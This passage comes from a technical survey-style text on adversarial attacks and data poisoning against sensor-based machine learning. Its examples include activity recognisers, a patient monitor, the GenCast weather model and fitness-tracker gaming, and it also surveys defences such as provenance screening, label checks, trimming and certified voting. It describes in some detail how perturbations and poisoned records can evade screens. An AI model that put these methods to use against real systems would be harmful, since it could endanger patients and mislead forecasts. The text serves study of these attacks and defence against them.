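which gives p of about 21%. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, an error caused by an attack would have to cost about 270 times as much as an ordinary one. That might be true of a fall alarm, but it is hard to imagine for a step counter. The real gain may also be smaller, because a new attacker can adapt, as in Chathoth and Lee's test on gait data.

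Because attackers often lack access to the victim's model, *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) tested whether inputs altered to fool one system also fool another. The attacker had full access to the first system but could only submit inputs to the second. The two systems differed in the type of model, the people who supplied the data, the position of the sensor on the body, or the dataset. Attacks that aimed for any wrong answer usually transferred. Attacks that aimed for a particular activity succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time. The journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2024), gives the same range. Success dropped sharply as the two systems' data became less alike.

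Someone who wants an insurance discount needs the model to classify sitting as walking, not just as any other activity, so the lower success rates apply. But they can buy the insurer's brand of watch and wear it on the same wrist, which removes much of the difference between the two systems.

In Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata's *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* (2022), the attacker controlled one of three sensors. The researchers used a public dataset in which ten people wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle during 12 activities. They trained the recogniser on eight people and attacked it with data from the other two. The attacker knew the model and could read and change the ankle data, but had no access to live data from the chest or wrist. A second neural network took the ankle readings and calculated how to change them.

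To train this second network, the attacker needed some idea of what the chest and wrist sensors would report. When the attacker had real recordings from all three sensors, more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the hardest pair (jogging classified as running). The success rate fell when the attacker had to guess the missing readings from data on five other people, and fell further with data on only three. The attacker could then usually still get arm raises classified as walking, but mostly failed to get them classified as jogging or jumping.

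The ankle sensor was a useful one for an attacker to control, because a model that used only that sensor recognised each activity at least 88% of the time. A model that used only the chest sensor recognised standing 48% of the time, so an attacker who controlled that sensor might have achieved less, as with the weights in the tunnel. The share of devices the attacker controls also matters. *Adversarial machine learning based partial-model attack in IoT* (2020) reports an 83% success rate against a system that combines data from 20 devices when the attacker controlled eight of them, or 40%, which the paper describes as a small portion.

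Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested a non-wearable patient monitor. It uses two Doppler motion sensors to tell whether a patient is lying in bed, turning over or walking around, or whether there are no vital signs. Attacks using the basic iterative method cut accuracy from 97.25% to 11.28% on "no vital signs" and from 93.26% to 68.71% on "lying on bed". The researchers warn that the monitor could report a patient without vital signs as lying in bed. The "no vital signs" recordings came from an empty room, so the experiment supports this warning only indirectly.

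The choice of limits may explain part of the difference between the two results. In both cases, the attacker could change each value by up to 1.70 units, which is about 36% of the signal's standard deviation in an empty room but only 4% with a breathing person in the bed. Yang and colleagues compare the changes with the signal's full range, which makes the empty-room limit look tiny, at about 2%. A tester should compare the limit with the normal variation in each class. Otherwise, the quietest class can look the most vulnerable simply because the attacker could make larger changes relative to its normal variation.

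### Whether a body or a device could produce the change

The experiments on worn sensors and the patient monitor altered recorded data. In the recordings Kurniawan and colleagues used, a ten-second window from the ankle sensor contains 500 readings on each of nine channels, or 4,500 values. Nobody can move a leg precisely enough to add a calculated change to each value. Modified firmware in the sensor could add these changes, and Kurniawan and colleagues assume a hacked device. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the monitor's data-collection system or its Wi-Fi connection.

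An attacker who controls every sensor can more simply send a recording of the desired activity than calculate small changes to the live signal. Small changes help only if somebody might compare the altered signal with the original, and in live use only the attacker has the original. Calculated changes may still be necessary when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because a recording of a walking ankle could clash with live readings from a resting wrist. A tester should therefore try replayed recordings first and then check whether a gradient search achieves more.

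An attacker can use Chathoth and Lee's 2025 attack without knowing the classifier's internals, but the changes differ for each input, so the attacker still needs software somewhere between the sensor and the classifier.

Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing are closer to physical interference. A moving body changes how radio waves travel through a room, and a receiver can pass its measurements of these changes to an activity recogniser. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes attackers who jam the signal and others who slightly alter the preamble, a known pattern at the start of each Wi-Fi packet. The receiver uses the preamble to measure the radio channel, so an attacker with a nearby transmitter can falsify the measurement by altering the preamble, without touching the receiver or its data.

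Wi-Fi sensing can monitor people without their consent, so the people it observes may be the ones who want to fool it. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) presents its attack as a defence of privacy.

### False storms in the GenCast weather model

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tests an evasion attack on GenCast, a Google model that learned to forecast the weather from historical data. GenCast takes two descriptions of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and predicts the next one. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps until a forecast remains. It then uses this forecast as an input for the following 12 hours, and so on. Repeating the process with different noise gives a range of possible forecasts.

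The inputs come from data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. The result is a global grid of estimated temperature, wind, pressure and other variables. Satellites supply about 90% of the data.

The attacker in the threat model wants to create a false forecast of extreme weather or hide a real event. They control one satellite in polar orbit, which passes over nearly every place on Earth about twice a day. They could be the state that operates the satellite, or someone who has hacked it or its ground station or tampered with its transmissions. The attack is white-box. Few practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues reported conditions that would allow white-box evasion, but weather models are an exception because many developers publish them in full.

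The attacker solves

choose δ to minimise A(f(X + δ)), with mean(δ) = 0 and SD(δ) ≤ ε for each variable,

where X is the pair of input grids, δ the change to them, and f(X + δ) the forecast for two days later. A measures how far that forecast is from what the attacker wants. For a false storm over London, A could be minus the lowest wind speed in a box around the city, so reducing A raises the wind everywhere in the box.

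A two-day forecast requires four rounds of 40 noise-removal steps, and calculating the gradient through all of them would take too much computing power. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each round with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low level, and drew new noise each time so that the attack would not depend on a single draw. After each of the 50 search steps, they subtracted the average change from each variable and scaled down the remaining change if it exceeded the limit. Without the two-step approximation, the attack achieved only 59% of its effect on wind and 34% on rain.

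Imgrund and colleagues set the limit ε at 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between the short-range forecast and the assimilated grid. They chose this figure to be cautious, since roughly 100 satellites supply data to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and an average satellite would account for about 1% of the observation error.

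They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez and Los Angeles, and a random time in 2022 for each. At the full limit, the attack raised the forecast by these averages:

| Variable | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Wind speed over 12 hours | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | 221 mm |

Forecasters would probably question a sudden 25-degree jump, so a cautious attacker would aim for a more believable change, which took less noise. On average, about 0.08% noise was enough to reach the threshold for an extreme event in temperature or wind, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. Two older attacks on diffusion models failed to reach the wind or rain thresholds within the limit, and only one of them reached the temperature threshold.

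The method limits the size of the changes but not their number, so the attacker can slightly alter every value in the grid. The abstract says that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that figure is not the share of measurements altered. It probably comes from the noise levels of 0.08% and 0.05%.

Imgrund and colleagues also concealed three real events by altering the data from two and a half days before each one peaked, using the full limit. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 showed no rain in the target region. It looked plausible because the storm rained itself out over the sea before reaching land. The 2006 European heat wave also disappeared from the forecast, even outside the target region, but the forecast overshot and gave 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. These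 three examples were chosen, so they show that concealment is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### How hard the false weather data are to detect

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender could notice the extra noise. They assumed the defender knew the exact amount of natural noise, which no weather service does, and used a chi-square test of the variance to look for an increase. For the smallest changes that produced an extreme forecast, the test detected 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% on temperature and 0.20% on rain. The older attacks needed much more noise, so the test detected more than 95% of them in every case but one.

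The low rates follow from how noise adds up. Independent errors add by their variances, so noise at the 0.25% limit raises the total standard deviation only by a factor of

√(1 + 0.0025²) ≈ 1.000003.

One global grid contains just over five million values. Even if all were independent, chance variation in the measured standard deviation would be about 100 times this increase.

Imgrund and colleagues conclude from these results that statistical detection is not a viable defence. That seems too strong, because their test measures only the amount of noise. The attack in the tunnel works because the small errors all push in the same direction, and a test for that pattern might work better. But the defender would have to look for many possible patterns, since the attacker could choose any place, date and kind of weather.

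### What the attack leaves out

The biggest gap between this test and a real attack is that the test changes the assimilated grid directly, while someone who controls a satellite can change only its raw readings, which assimilation then combines with all the other data. A satellite measures radiation, from which the assimilation software infers temperature and humidity at many heights at once. One satellite may therefore be unable to produce some patterns of small changes in the grid, even if the total amount of noise is realistic. So far, the attack has been shown only by changing the grid file itself. Someone who had broken into the forecasting centre's computers could do that, but could probably also change the finished forecast.

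Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their low noise limit compensates for it. They also expect the gap to close, because newer models forecast directly from observations, which would let an attacker calculate the gradient for each raw reading. Snell's *From space to forecast* (2026) covers ECMWF's interest in using AI to get more out of satellite data.

The attacker also needs the model itself. Without it, they might need 1,000 or more queries, which would take about 500 days on a system that produces one forecast every 12 hours. Weather services also update their forecasts continually, so the attacker would have to alter the data again for each update to keep a false storm in the forecast until people act on it.

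It is also unclear how much of the weakness is specific to learned models. The real atmosphere is sensitive to small differences, and forecasters who use physics-based models already search for the small changes that grow fastest to estimate a forecast's uncertainty. All the experiments targeted GenCast. Running the altered grids through a physics-based model would have shown whether it also predicted the false storms. If it didn't, comparing the two forecasts could help a defender, although Imgrund and colleagues point out that the defender could not tell from a disagreement which forecast was wrong.

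### Responses and later tests

Imgrund and colleagues reported the weakness to GenCast's developers and recommended delaying the large-scale use of such models unless weather services can fully trust their data sources. NOAA launched a set of AI-based global forecast models in late 2025, as Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026) reports. The GenCast results give NOAA a reason to run the same test on its models, though they do not show how vulnerable those models are.

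Other researchers have since attacked weather models under different restrictions. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) split the weather data into components that vary at different scales in space and time, and set a separate limit on the changes to each. This kept the altered data close to the original while steering the forecast towards a local target. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast itself to generate the changes, so that they resemble plausible weather.

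Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, carried out a white-box attack on FourCastNet, a weather model with 20 variables. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after five days. When they changed only the near-ground temperature, the forecast moved clearly towards the target. When they changed the temperature only over South America, the forecast for that region changed but did not match the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions and dilutes a local change. This is some evidence that an attacker with access to one region would achieve less than one with a satellite that covers the globe.

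They describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. In total size, the temperature-only change was 0.565 times the noise. But the noise was spread over all 20 variables, and the attack concentrated its changes in one. Each altered temperature therefore moved by about

0.565 × √20 ≈ 2.5

times as much as in the noise. The attack also left wind and pressure untouched, which Arif and colleagues count as a success, since it limits what an observer could notice. In the real atmosphere, these variables are linked to temperature, so a check that compares them might catch the change. Their attack, like the one on GenCast, altered gridded data and not the readings of any instrument.

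### People who change what they do

People can fool a system that measures them without altering any numbers. They can change their behaviour, or what the sensor is exposed to, and let the device record it correctly. The change can also be large. For example, a fitness tracker's maker does not know how much its customers walked yesterday, so 4,000 extra steps may not look suspicious.

The standard theory comes from *Strategic Classification* (2016) by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. An organisation announces a scoring rule, and each person, with true behaviour x, chooses the displayed behaviour x′ that maximises

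gain from the score at x′ − cost of changing from x to x′.

Suppose an insurer pays customers $1 for every day with at least 10,000 steps, and every 1,000 extra steps cost a customer $0.25 in time and effort. Customers will add up to 4,000 steps to earn the dollar, so everyone who already walks more than 6,000 will reach 10,000. If they add the steps by walking, the insurer gets the extra exercise it wanted.

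If a gadget can fake 1,000 steps for $0.02, a dollar buys 50,000 false steps, and anyone can qualify without walking. The rule and the recorded steps are the same whether the steps are real or faked, so an operator has to find out which way of raising the score is cheapest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), which separates effort that improves the person's real situation from effort that improves only the score.

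The insurer could raise the threshold. If faking cost $0.25 per 1,000 steps, people could profitably add up to 4,000, so a threshold of 14,000 would exclude everyone who really walks fewer than 10,000. But an honest customer who walks 11,000 steps would have to walk further or cheat to get a discount they had already earned. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examines this burden on people who deserve a good score.

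The insurer could also make cheating riskier. If a cheat has a 1% chance each day of losing a full year's discount of $365, the expected loss is $3.65 a day, more than the $1 a day gained by cheating. This deters people only if the insurer can reliably tell a cheat from someone with an unusual walk, because honest customers would face the same penalty after a false alarm.

Ways to fake steps are well documented, though it is unclear how many people use them. In *Unfit Bits* (2015), the artists Tega Brain and Surya Mattu showed how to produce activity data by attaching a fitness tracker to objects such as a metronome or an electric drill. At 120 beats a minute, a metronome would reach 10,000 steps in about 83 minutes if the tracker counted every beat. The accelerometer works properly and the movement is real, so encryption, better authentication and tamper-proof firmware would not help. In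 *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving* (2017), Hossein Fereidooni and colleagues worked out how Fitbit trackers communicated with the company's server and submitted false activity records, an attack that better authentication can stop.

Employers that monitor computer use face the same problem. In June 2024, Bloomberg cited filings by the US bank Wells Fargo with a financial regulator in reporting that the bank had dismissed more than a dozen employees over simulated keyboard activity. An employee can look busy by running a program that generates keystrokes, plugging in a device that the computer recognises as a mouse, or putting an ordinary mouse on a moving platform. Monitoring software on the computer may detect the program, but the platform makes a real mouse register movement, so the readings are genuine.

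Keystrokes are also a poor measure of work. An employee reading a long contract may appear idle, and one who simulates activity may be doing the job well. If the score counted finished work, moving the mouse would not raise it, although people would then look for ways to fake that too.

The operator can test a system like this by telling a group of volunteers how the score works, paying them to raise it by any safe and legal means, and recording how much money and time each method takes. A gradient search is of little use here. Some volunteers will walk more, and others will use a metronome to produce false steps. If the cheapest method costs less than the reward and doesn't improve the outcome the operator cares about, the operator will pay rewards for no benefit, even if the model is perfectly accurate on honest users.

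## Screening training data before it is used

Data screening means finding suspect records before training and either removing them or giving them less weight. A team would normally start with methods that need only each record's source, then examine labels and errors, and look inside a trained network last. Each method assumes that false records differ from genuine ones in a particular way, so an attacker can evade it by creating false records without that difference.

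### Leaving out one source at a time

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, describe a regulator that places sensors around factories to learn how emissions affect a city's air. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to the sensors on days when the air is likely to be good, so that the model does not connect the chemical with pollution. The manager can't reach the sensors at other factories, so the false records all come from the same place. The screening method relies on this:

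1. Link each record to its provenance, such as the device, site, user or firmware version it came from.
2. Group the records by whichever of these an attacker is most likely to control.
3. Train the model on all the data, then again without each group in turn.
4. Compare the models on trusted test data, and drop a group if the model does better without it by more than a set margin.

To set the margin, the operator repeatedly adds a group of trusted records to the training data and measures how much the model's performance changes. Baracaldo and colleagues ran 20 such trials and used the average change plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest sources would exceed that margin by chance, so an operator with few sources may want a wider one.

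Earlier methods tested records one by one. Testing them in groups is much faster, and a group affects the model more visibly than a single record does. With one group for each of the 100 people in the CAPTURE-24 training set, testing would take 101 training runs instead of hundreds of thousands.

In a simulation with ten honest devices and two compromised ones, the method needed at least 100 trusted records before it worked better than no defence. With 380, it did almost as well as removing exactly the false records. It still helped when seven out of ten devices were compromised. These tests used artificial data with only two measurements per record, so a real activity recogniser would probably need more trusted data.

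An operator without trusted data can set aside part of each source's records for testing. When judging a source, the operator leaves that source's records out of the test set so that the source cannot influence its own result. In a test on handwritten digits, this method helped only when less than 25% of the data was false.

Two compromised devices can also make each other harder to detect. Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a model that learns a threshold whose correct value was 0. Device A added false records at 5 and device B added them at 2.5, which together moved the threshold to 4.54. Removing A's records moved the threshold back towards 0, so the model's predictions stopped matching B's false records, which were still in the test set. Measured accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A look like a useful source. The method could still catch B, so the researchers recommend rechecking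 the other sources whenever one is removed. With k sources, this can increase training runs from about k to about k².

The method assumes that nobody can forge provenance and that the attacker controls only some of the sources. It can miss an attacker who spreads the poison over hundreds of fake accounts, each with a negligible effect. It can also miss targeted poisoning if the operator compares only average accuracy.

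Grouping records is harder when each one combines readings from many sensors, as in a water plant. *Countermeasures against Data Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs* (Maisuria, 2024), a set of research slides, proposes training several versions of the model, each without some of the sensors. The operator then looks for sensors whose readings push the model's parameters in an unusual direction. The slides report that this method identified the hacked sensors in data from the SWaT plant but took a long time to train.

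### Comparing labels with those of similar records

Label flipping does not alter the readings, so it leaves no strange-looking data to notice, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. The operator has to check whether the label fits the readings.

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes a method that compares each record with its k nearest neighbours, the k records with the most similar readings. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a set threshold, the method gives the record that label. Suppose a window labelled "standing" has five nearest neighbours, four of them labelled "sitting". If the threshold is 80% or less, the method changes the window's label to "sitting".

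The test of relabelling used 100 training records from each of three datasets: tumour measurements, handwritten digits and emails. An attack that searched for the most harmful 20% of labels to flip multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on the tumour data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the emails. After relabelling, the error rate was close to its level before the attack on the tumour and email data, and slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

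The best number of neighbours, k, depends on how many labels an attacker has flipped, which the operator doesn't know. A larger k worked better when many labels were flipped, and a smaller k worked better when few or none were. Paudice and colleagues used a small trusted dataset to choose k.

Checking each label against those of its nearest neighbours assumes that similar readings usually have the same label, which is doubtful for sitting and standing. The check also misses groups of similar records with the same false label, a particular problem with sensor data because consecutive windows from one recording are so similar. If a contributor labels an hour of walking as "sitting", the nearest neighbours of each false window are probably other false windows from the same hour. An operator can prevent this by choosing neighbours only from other contributors, although an attacker with several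 accounts could submit similar recordings from each.

Shahid and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing neighbours only from trusted data, such as recordings checked against video. Their method gives every incoming record the most common label among its trusted neighbours, whatever label the contributor submitted. This makes flipped labels harmless, but it also discards honest ones, so the crowd contributes only readings and all information about what they mean comes from the trusted set. In the experiment, the trusted windows came from the same pool as the rest of the training data. A real trusted set would usually contain different people from the crowd, which makes matching harder.

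### Fitting, trimming and fitting again

When a model predicts a number, such as a dose or a demand forecast, there may be no label to compare. The operator can use trimmed fitting to look for records that fit the model poorly. In the version by Jagielski and colleagues, the operator estimates how many records are false, fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors and refits the model on those. The operator then recalculates the errors for all records, including those left out, and repeats the process until the selection stops changing.

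Suppose an electricity company wants to learn how much demand rises for each degree above 20 °C. It has five honest records, in which demand rises by exactly 2 MW per degree, and two false ones. The model is a line through zero, demand = b × degrees, and least squares gives

b = (sum of degrees × demand) / (sum of degrees²).

The company correctly guesses that two records are false, so it keeps five each time. With all seven records, b = 115 / 116, or 0.99. The errors in MW are:

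| Record | First fit, b = 0.99 | Second fit, b = 1.18 | Third fit, b = 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree, 2 MW | 1.01 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 2 degrees, 4 MW | 2.02 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 3 degrees, 6 MW | 3.03 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 4 degrees, 8 MW | 4.03 | 3.27 | 0 |
| 5 degrees, 10 MW | 5.04 | 4.09 | 0 |
| 5 degrees, 1 MW (false) | 3.96 | 4.91 | 9 |
| 6 degrees, 0 MW (false) | 5.95 | 7.09 | 12 |

After the first fit, the company drops the two records with the largest errors, which are one false record and the honest record at 5 degrees. The second fit is slightly better, and the two false records now have the largest errors, so the third fit leaves them out. It uses only honest records and gives the right answer.

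The result depends on how many false records the company assumes there are. If it assumes one, the fit settles at 1.44 and still includes a false record. If it assumes three, the fit settles at 0.85, but it still includes one false record and leaves out the genuine records at 4 and 5 degrees.

The result also depends on the starting selection of records, which the published method chooses at random. If it chooses the two false records and the three coolest honest ones, the fit stops immediately at 0.44, because those five already have the smallest errors. The company should therefore try several starting selections and keep the fit with the smallest total error.

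Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, found that trimming real data also depends on how well the defender guesses the share of poisoned records. They poisoned three datasets at 4% and cleaned them with guesses from 0 to 10%. Guessing too low left poison in, and guessing too high removed useful honest records. They criticise Jagielski and colleagues for testing the method with the true share, which a defender wouldn't know. Their own version searches for the share, and they report that it worked on 26 datasets. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the model and did not design the poison to survive trimming.

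Instead of deleting records, an operator can give large errors less weight. Müller and colleagues also tested poison on the warfarin data, which came from 59 contributors. They added 2% false records, about as many as an average contributor supplied. The median error across seven kinds of model rose by 29%, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by 21%. Huber regression, one of the seven, squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, and its error rose by less than 1%. An operator could try Huber regression before any screening, since it doesn't require guessing the share of false records.

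Trimmed fitting assumes that false records have large errors. It misses records that pull the model only slightly, which may not matter unless there are many of them. It is also less suited to neural networks, which can be flexible enough to fit both genuine and false records.

### Looking for backdoors inside a trained network

A network can fit some false records well, including backdoored ones. Once it has learned to connect the double flick of the wrist with "walking", it makes no error on the poisoned windows, so the operator can't find them by looking for errors. The operator can instead examine the network's internal representation, which is the list of numbers it computes from each window before choosing an activity. Ordinary walking and sitting with a flick both lead to "walking", but perhaps through different representations.

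Brandon Tran and colleagues proposed a test based on this idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The operator trains a network on all the data and collects the representations of all records with one label. The next step is to find the direction v in which these representations vary most. Each record then gets the score

((r − r̄) · v)²,

where r is its representation and r̄ the average for that label. Suppose 95 genuine walking windows lie around 0 in this direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and five windows with the flick lie at 6. The average is 0.3, so each window with the flick scores about 32, while the genuine ones score about 1.1 on average. The operator removes the highest scores and trains a new network.

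Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, splits the representations for each label into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may consist of backdoored records, and the operator can inspect or remove it.

Neither test requires the operator to know the trigger. But both depend on the trigger leaving a clear trace in the network, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes this as a weakness of such screens because an attacker can craft poison whose representations lie close to those of clean records. A clean dataset can also contain a small, distinct group, such as people who walk with a stick, whose records may form the kind of small cluster that the operator is looking for.

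### Asking a language model to check the data

Most of the methods so far need labelled data or a trained model of the system. Mithsara and colleagues tested whether a general language model could find and repair flipped labels without special training. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on three public activity datasets.

The researchers prompted the language model to act as an expert and reason step by step. They gave it a stretch of sensor readings as text (100 consecutive readings for two datasets and 500 for the third) and asked whether the activity label had been poisoned. The model described the expected pattern for each activity, compared it with the readings and suggested a label. The researchers tried prompts with no labelled examples, with one example per activity and with a few.

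They flipped labels both between similar activities and between unlike ones. Without examples, the results across the three datasets were:

| Model | Flipped labels detected | Detected labels repaired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% |

With a few examples per activity, all three models scored 100% on both measures. With one example, GPT-4 and Gemini were also reported to score 100%, but the detailed results show that both relabelled a window of stair climbing as "walking".

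These figures are weak evidence of how useful the method would be, because every window in the test had a false label. A program that always answered "poisoned" would also have detected 100%. The GPT-3.5 results suggest that this is a real concern. On one dataset, the model detected 97% of the flipped labels but repaired only 13% of those correctly, while random guessing among the other five activities would have been right 20% of the time. The study doesn't show how many correct labels the models would have changed.

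The percentages also seem to be based on only 30 results per dataset, one for each combination of true and false label. Even with 30 successes out of 30, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%.

GPT-4 took 12 to 25 seconds per answer, although the 100 readings cover only two seconds of movement on one dataset. At that speed, checking the 922,199 windows of CAPTURE-24 one after another would take between four and nine months. A nearest-neighbour model took about a hundredth of a second per check and repaired every label on two of the datasets, but only 63% on the third, where GPT-4 with examples repaired all of them. The nearest-neighbour model needed about 41,000 labelled samples per activity, so GPT-4's main advantage is that it needs only a few examples. Its main disadvantages are that it is slow and that the operator has to send people's movement data to another company.

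Mithsara and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. Their label flips between similar activities are harder to notice, but the researchers did not choose them to fool a language model. An attacker could query the same public model, find out which false labels it accepts and submit only those. When given no examples, GPT-3.5 accepted a window of climbing stairs labelled as going downstairs, so an attacker could have found at least one such label. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the attacker can query those too. A better test would mix correctly and falsely labelled windows, including some false ones that the attacker has already tried on the model.

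### Attacks designed to pass the screen

Any screen that looks for unusual records has this problem. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such screens, which remove a record if

- it lies far from the average of its class,
- it lies far from that average along the line that joins the two classes,
- a model trained on all the data makes a large error on it,
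- it doesn't fit the few main patterns that explain most of the data, or
- it lies far from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each of the five screens removed the most suspicious 5% of records in each class. The screens stopped all the older attacks tested. The new attacks got past all five screens, using false records equal to 3% of the clean data. They raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a spam filter and from 12% to 29% on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

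One idea behind the attacks is to put the false records close together. In a tight group of five or more, the records are each other's nearest neighbours, so none looks isolated. The model also tends to fit the group, which keeps the errors on those records small. Koh and colleagues proved that the attacker loses little by grouping records this way. For some common linear classifiers, two distinct false records, repeated as often as necessary, can do as much damage as any larger number of distinct records. Adding a little random noise to the copies stops the defender from simply deleting duplicates.

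An attacker can also get past screens based on class averages. A small group of poisoned records cannot shift those averages very far, so the attacker searches for the most harmful records that stay within the screen's limits.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which is more than most real attackers know. The experiments covered only linear classifiers on images and text. A person might also notice that some of the false records look odd, since a false email only had to contain a plausible number of each word and did not have to form sentences. A person would find it much harder to spot false accelerometer readings.

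Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are suited to errors that arise independently, such as those caused by noise. Like the neighbour check on the Colorado rain gauges, these detectors can fail when one attacker controls several records at once.

### What the defender can still do

Operators can also use trusted reference data to defend against poisoning. Testing the trained model on these data, as in the provenance method, is more useful than using them to calibrate the screen. Calibration on clean data is not enough, because Koh and colleagues produced effective attacks even when they fixed the limits for the class averages on clean data in advance. Testing the model reveals the harm a false record does on inputs that the trusted data cover, even if the record looks normal.

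Another defence is to limit the influence of every source, even those that don't look suspicious, for example by capping the number of records per contributor. As with pooled data, this doesn't help much if one person can open a thousand accounts.

A certified bound goes further by guaranteeing mathematically that no attack within a given budget can move the output beyond a certain point, even if the attacker knows the defence. The median has such a bound. In the earlier example of 1,000 temperature readings, an attacker who replaces any 50 of them with any values can raise the median by at most about 0.6 °C. However, even without an attack, the median's random error is about 25% larger than the mean's, which is like discarding 36% of the readings.

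For classifiers, voting can provide a similar guarantee. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* mentions a 2020 approach by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi that uses an ensemble, a set of models that vote. The operator uses a fixed rule to divide the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each and takes the most common answer. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "walking", 12 vote "sitting" and three vote for something else. A false record affects only the model for its own group, and at worst that model switches from "walking" to "sitting". After 11 such switches, "walking" still leads by 24 votes to 23. Eleven false records therefore cannot change this output, whatever they contain. If the operator keeps all the data from each contributor in one group, the guarantee covers 11 dishonest contributors.

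Splitting the data into groups means each model learns from much less of it. With 50 groups, each model would learn from only two of the 100 people in the CAPTURE-24 training set, which is probably too few to recognise a stranger's movements reliably. With ten groups, each model learns from ten people, but even a unanimous vote withstands only four dishonest contributors, compared with 24 for a unanimous vote of 50. An operator can measure the loss in accuracy by comparing the vote with a single model trained on all the data. The guarantee is also only that the attacker can't change the answer, which may have been wrong to begin with.

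Other bounds apply to the screens themselves. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues worked on bounding the damage that poison can do after a screen has removed outliers. Müller and colleagues note that, in the same work, two distance-based screens failed on a dataset of film reviews. A bound can be useful even when the result is bad, because the operator then knows not to rely on the screen.

### Honest data that look false

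Most screens remove records because they are unusual, but many legitimate records are unusual too. Losing a few odd emails from a spam filter's training data may not matter much, but the odd records in a health study or a weather archive may be the ones people most need the model to get right.

Koh and colleagues tested screens that removed 5% of the data when at most about 3% was false. Even if a screen had ranked every false record as more suspicious than every genuine one, over two fifths of the records it deleted would have been genuine. Without an attack, all the deleted records would have been genuine.

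Screening is particularly likely to mishandle data from older users. Shahid and colleagues used data from volunteers aged 19 to 48, and one of the datasets that Mithsara and colleagues used came from volunteers aged 18 to 46. If an 80-year-old walks slowly with a frame, the most similar windows in such a trusted set may show a young person standing. The label check would then change a correct "walking" to "standing", and the model would learn the mistake. Leaving out one source at a time can fail in a similar way, because removing the only older contributor may improve the score if the trusted test data contain only younger people.

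Relabelling each example by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours can erase rare activities, because they may have too few examples to form a majority. If a dataset contains three falls, each has at most two other falls among its five nearest neighbours. If the remaining neighbours are all labelled "lying down", the vote relabels the fall as lying down.

Trimming the training records with the largest errors can remove real extremes. If a forecaster trains on ten years of daily records, trimming 5% of them removes about 180 days. Those days might include every heatwave in the decade, and the model would then be least reliable when demand for electricity is highest.

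Voting can have a similar effect to deleting data, even though it keeps all of it. If only one of 100 contributors uses a walking frame, 49 of the 50 models were trained without data from one and can outvote the model that had it.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this kind of harm on images. One of their datasets shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and water birds on land are the rarest combination. They tested EPIc, the method from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that repeatedly removes training records whose effect on the model is unlike that of the others. EPIc removed rare honest images along with the poison. In one case, removing these images lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group from 55% to 41%. Stricter settings removed more poison but also more of the rare images.

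The study also tested methods with the opposite purpose, meant to help rare groups by giving more weight to records that are hard for a model to learn. In one experiment, one of these methods picked out 94.6% of the rarest clean images and only 5.0% of the common ones, but also 98.5% of the poisoned ones. The extra weight could raise an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining these methods with poisoning defences did not solve the problem. The study used no sensor data, so the size of the effect on a step counter or a weather model is unknown. The cause, that rare and false records are both hard to learn, is likely to be the same.

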